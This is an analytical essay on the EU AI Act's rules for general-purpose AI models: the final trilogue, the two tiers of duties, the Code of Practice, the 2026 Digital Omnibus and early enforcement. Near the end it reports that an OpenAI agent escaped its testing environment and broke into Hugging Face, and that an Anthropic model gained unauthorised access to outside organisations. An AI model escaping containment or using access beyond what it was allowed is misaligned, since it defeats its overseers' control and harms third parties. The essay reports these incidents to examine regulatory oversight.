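The final trilogue began on 6 December and ran much longer than planned. By the next day, the media reported a compromise on foundation models, while the negotiators were still arguing about facial recognition. They reached a political agreement on the whole Act on 8 December. Hacker had expected the compromise to follow Spain's text of 28 November, and the agreement did keep binding duties for model developers, which France, Germany and Italy had opposed.

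In its press statement of 10 December, *EU AI Act* (2023), the German AI Association welcomed the deal as a decisive step towards legal certainty, although ten days earlier it had agreed with much of the three governments' position. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) called the agreement extremely important but criticised its treatment of foundation models and open source. The details were not yet settled, and officials and experts expected to work on the wording until 9 February 2024.

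## The final rules compared with the brief, and their application since 2025

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The final text keeps the main feature of Spain's November 2023 proposal, which is that all GPAI providers have some duties and providers of models "with systemic risk" have more. According to the European Commission, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025, such as GPT-4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

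### Two tiers of duties

The lower tier is mostly about disclosure. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires every provider to:

- document the model, including the training and testing process and the evaluation results, and hand this over when national authorities or the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models) ask for it;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
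- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

The first two duties don't apply to providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

A model is in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Spain's November text and ten times the one Philipp Hacker had recommended. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold if their capabilities or impact are equivalent, and under its guidance, autonomy and tool use can be decisive factors. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic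 risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers in the upper tier four further duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

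### One model below the threshold and one above it

A language model trained with 5×10^24 FLOP, half the 10^25 threshold, would still count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines. They set the bar at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

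The company has all four lower-tier duties if it keeps the model closed, but only the copyright policy and the public summary if it releases the model as open source. In either case, Article 53 does not require it to reduce any risk it finds.

According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a company that trains a model with 3×10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for systemic risk or learning that it will. Unless the company successfully contests the presumption of systemic risk, it then has the four lower-tier duties and the four upper-tier ones, even if it releases the model as open source. Open-source release does make the cybersecurity duty less useful, because protecting the parameters from theft matters mainly before anyone can download them.

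### What became of the measures in the brief

Maham and Küspert made their own argument for direct rules for foundation models, but took the specific duties from Parliament's text. The final Act is closer to their general conclusion than to the list of duties they endorsed.

| Measure | Where the brief stood | What the EU adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Direct binding rules for developers | SNV's own conclusion | Yes, for all GPAI models, with fines |
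| Reducing foreseeable risks | Parliament's duty for every foundation model, which the brief endorsed | Only for models with systemic risk |
| Independent experts in testing | Parliament's example of a suitable method, which the brief endorsed | Not in Articles 53 or 55; the voluntary Code of Practice asks for external evaluation in certain circumstances |
| Interpretability and corrigibility | Part of Parliament's list, which the brief endorsed as a whole | Not in Articles 53 or 55 |
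| Central oversight | Parliament's plan for an AI Office that monitors and reports, which the brief endorsed | Yes, and stronger: the Commission alone supervises GPAI models and can fine their providers |

The second row matters most for SNV's argument. If the image model behind the careers brochures were below the threshold and closed, its developer would have to document its tests and tell the publisher about the model's limitations, but Article 53 would not oblige the developer to correct the pictures. The Act therefore gives downstream companies some of the information they lacked but leaves many inherited flaws in place.

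The lower tier's requirements are similar to the model data sheets that France, Germany and Italy proposed in November 2023. The main difference is that the requirements are mandatory, and the Commission can fine developers that ignore them.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

Article 3 of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain. The impact can result from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

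The definition also covers large-scale cases of what SNV called accidents and misuse, because it does not distinguish between a model failing and someone abusing it.

The three risks that SNV itself called systemic fit the definition less well. Concentrated economic power may harm society as a whole, but it is hard to describe as specific to a model's capabilities. Even if the Commission read the definition more broadly, Article 55 requires each provider to evaluate and mitigate only the risks of its own models, and no company has much reason to reduce its market share.

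Ideological homogenization comes closer, since developers could measure a model's political leanings. But a mediocre model with hundreds of millions of users could narrow public debate as much as a highly capable one. The speed of adoption is relevant to the definition only insofar as it affects the models' reach.

### The Code of Practice and Interface's assessment

The Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but doesn't explain in detail how. The Code of Practice of July 2025 provides that detail. Providers may use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't use it must demonstrate another adequate way of complying. As in Spain's 2023 proposal, the code supports legal duties and does not replace them.

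A week after the code was published, Interface released *From Code to Compliance*, an assessment by Lisa Soder, acting head of its work on technical AI governance, and Ema Prović. Soder and Prović (2025) report that 13 scientists led the drafting, which took eleven months and involved more than 1,000 participants. OpenAI and Mistral had already signed up, although Mistral was one of the companies whose lobbying reportedly turned France against binding rules in 2023.

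The code's first two chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third applies only to models with systemic risk and requires a provider to define in advance how much risk it will accept. The provider then tests the model at set points during development, compares the results with those limits, and decides whether to proceed, add safeguards or stop. It also has to send the AI Office a report on the model when the model reaches the market or shortly afterwards. Soder and Prović note that OpenAI and Anthropic already had similar voluntary policies, but that the code is more specific about what to test and when.

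Their main criticism concerns the threshold. The drafters meant the third chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at a time, whereas about 33 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Soder and Prović call this a notable discrepancy and the threshold a "crude proxy". But 33 is the number of models, not providers. If each provider had three models above the threshold, there would be 11 providers, well within the intended range. There are stronger reasons to revise the threshold. Article 51 requires the Commission to update it when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and Maham and Küspert had acknowledged in a footnote that computation is not the only source of capability. The Commission lists the threshold as under review.

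Soder and Prović also doubted whether the AI Office could recruit enough experts to scrutinise well-resourced companies, and whether it would withstand pressure from the US government. They recommended hiring from technology companies and research institutions, as the British AI Safety Institute had done, and updating the code regularly. They pointed out that earlier drafts of the code had contained provisions for whistleblowers, but the final version only refers to the existing EU directive, which probably would not protect employees in the United States.

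Prović worked at the AI Office as a policy officer, which the paper discloses. According to the disclosure, the views are the authors' own, but the Commission may review its staff's publications for accuracy and sensitive information. The paper's praise for the code is therefore not fully independent. Its doubts about the AI Office's capacity are more persuasive because Prović was criticising her own employer's readiness.

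Interface also lobbied for such rules. The entry *EU-Gesetz zur künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025) in the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister), active from 30 June 2025 to 14 April 2026, records the organisation's support for European legislation with binding rules and effective state oversight for general-purpose AI. The entry specifies no threshold or particular duty, but it shows that this was the organisation's own position and not only that of individual papers.

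### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It left the duties for GPAI models, the threshold and the fines for their providers unchanged. It postponed the rules for most high-risk applications from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for those in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. For at least 16 months, the Commission can therefore enforce duties on model developers while most duties for high-risk applications don't yet apply. The 2021 draft, by contrast, had rules for applications and practically none for the models underneath.

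The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. ChatGPT now falls under the AI Office, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. National authorities still supervise a tutoring app or contract tool from another company, even if it runs on the same model. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect business premises in the EU and make companies' commitments legally binding.

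Three smaller changes bear on SNV's concerns:

- The supplier of a model used in a high-risk application has to agree in writing with the application's provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule, which will apply together with the other high-risk duties.
- Model providers may, as an exception, process sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin to find and correct harmful biases. The amendment expressly does not oblige them to look for any.
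- The Commission can no longer approve a GPAI code of practice through an implementing act. It now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and following the code does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies.

The amended Act also states that the AI Office must receive adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July.

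### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied to providers for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them, order corrective measures and impose fines. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a fine can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for any company with a turnover below 500 million euros, so a start-up with a turnover of 10 million euros could in theory be fined more than its annual revenue, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

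On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

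The AI Office also opened channels for public complaints and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel partly fills the gap that Soder and Prović had identified, though it does not by itself protect whistleblowers from dismissal. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, downstream companies can use a third channel to complain that a model's provider has failed in its duties on documentation, copyright or cybersecurity. A publisher using a poorly documented image model could complain this way.

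Two incidents that summer were the first major test of the rules. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face case from a company blog post. At a press briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

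In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. If this account is right, it supports SNV's case for binding rules, because a supervisor that relied on voluntary cooperation would have had to accept the documents it was given. The commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests without naming the companies. She said they covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The AI Office is therefore asking about external evaluation even though Article 55 doesn't explicitly require it.

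It is still uncertain whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a GPAI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market, and lawyers argue that this exempts testing. But Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development. The exclusion would also be a weak defence if the agents ran on models that the companies were already selling. If the exclusion does apply, the law has a serious gap, since a model can evidently do damage before it is released.

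Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the AI Office was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. The proceedings could begin that month or slip into January, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). These would be the first formal cases under the GPAI rules. If the Commission imposed a fine, the Court of Justice could cancel, reduce or increase it. Only that court can rule authoritatively on how far the exclusion for research and development extends.
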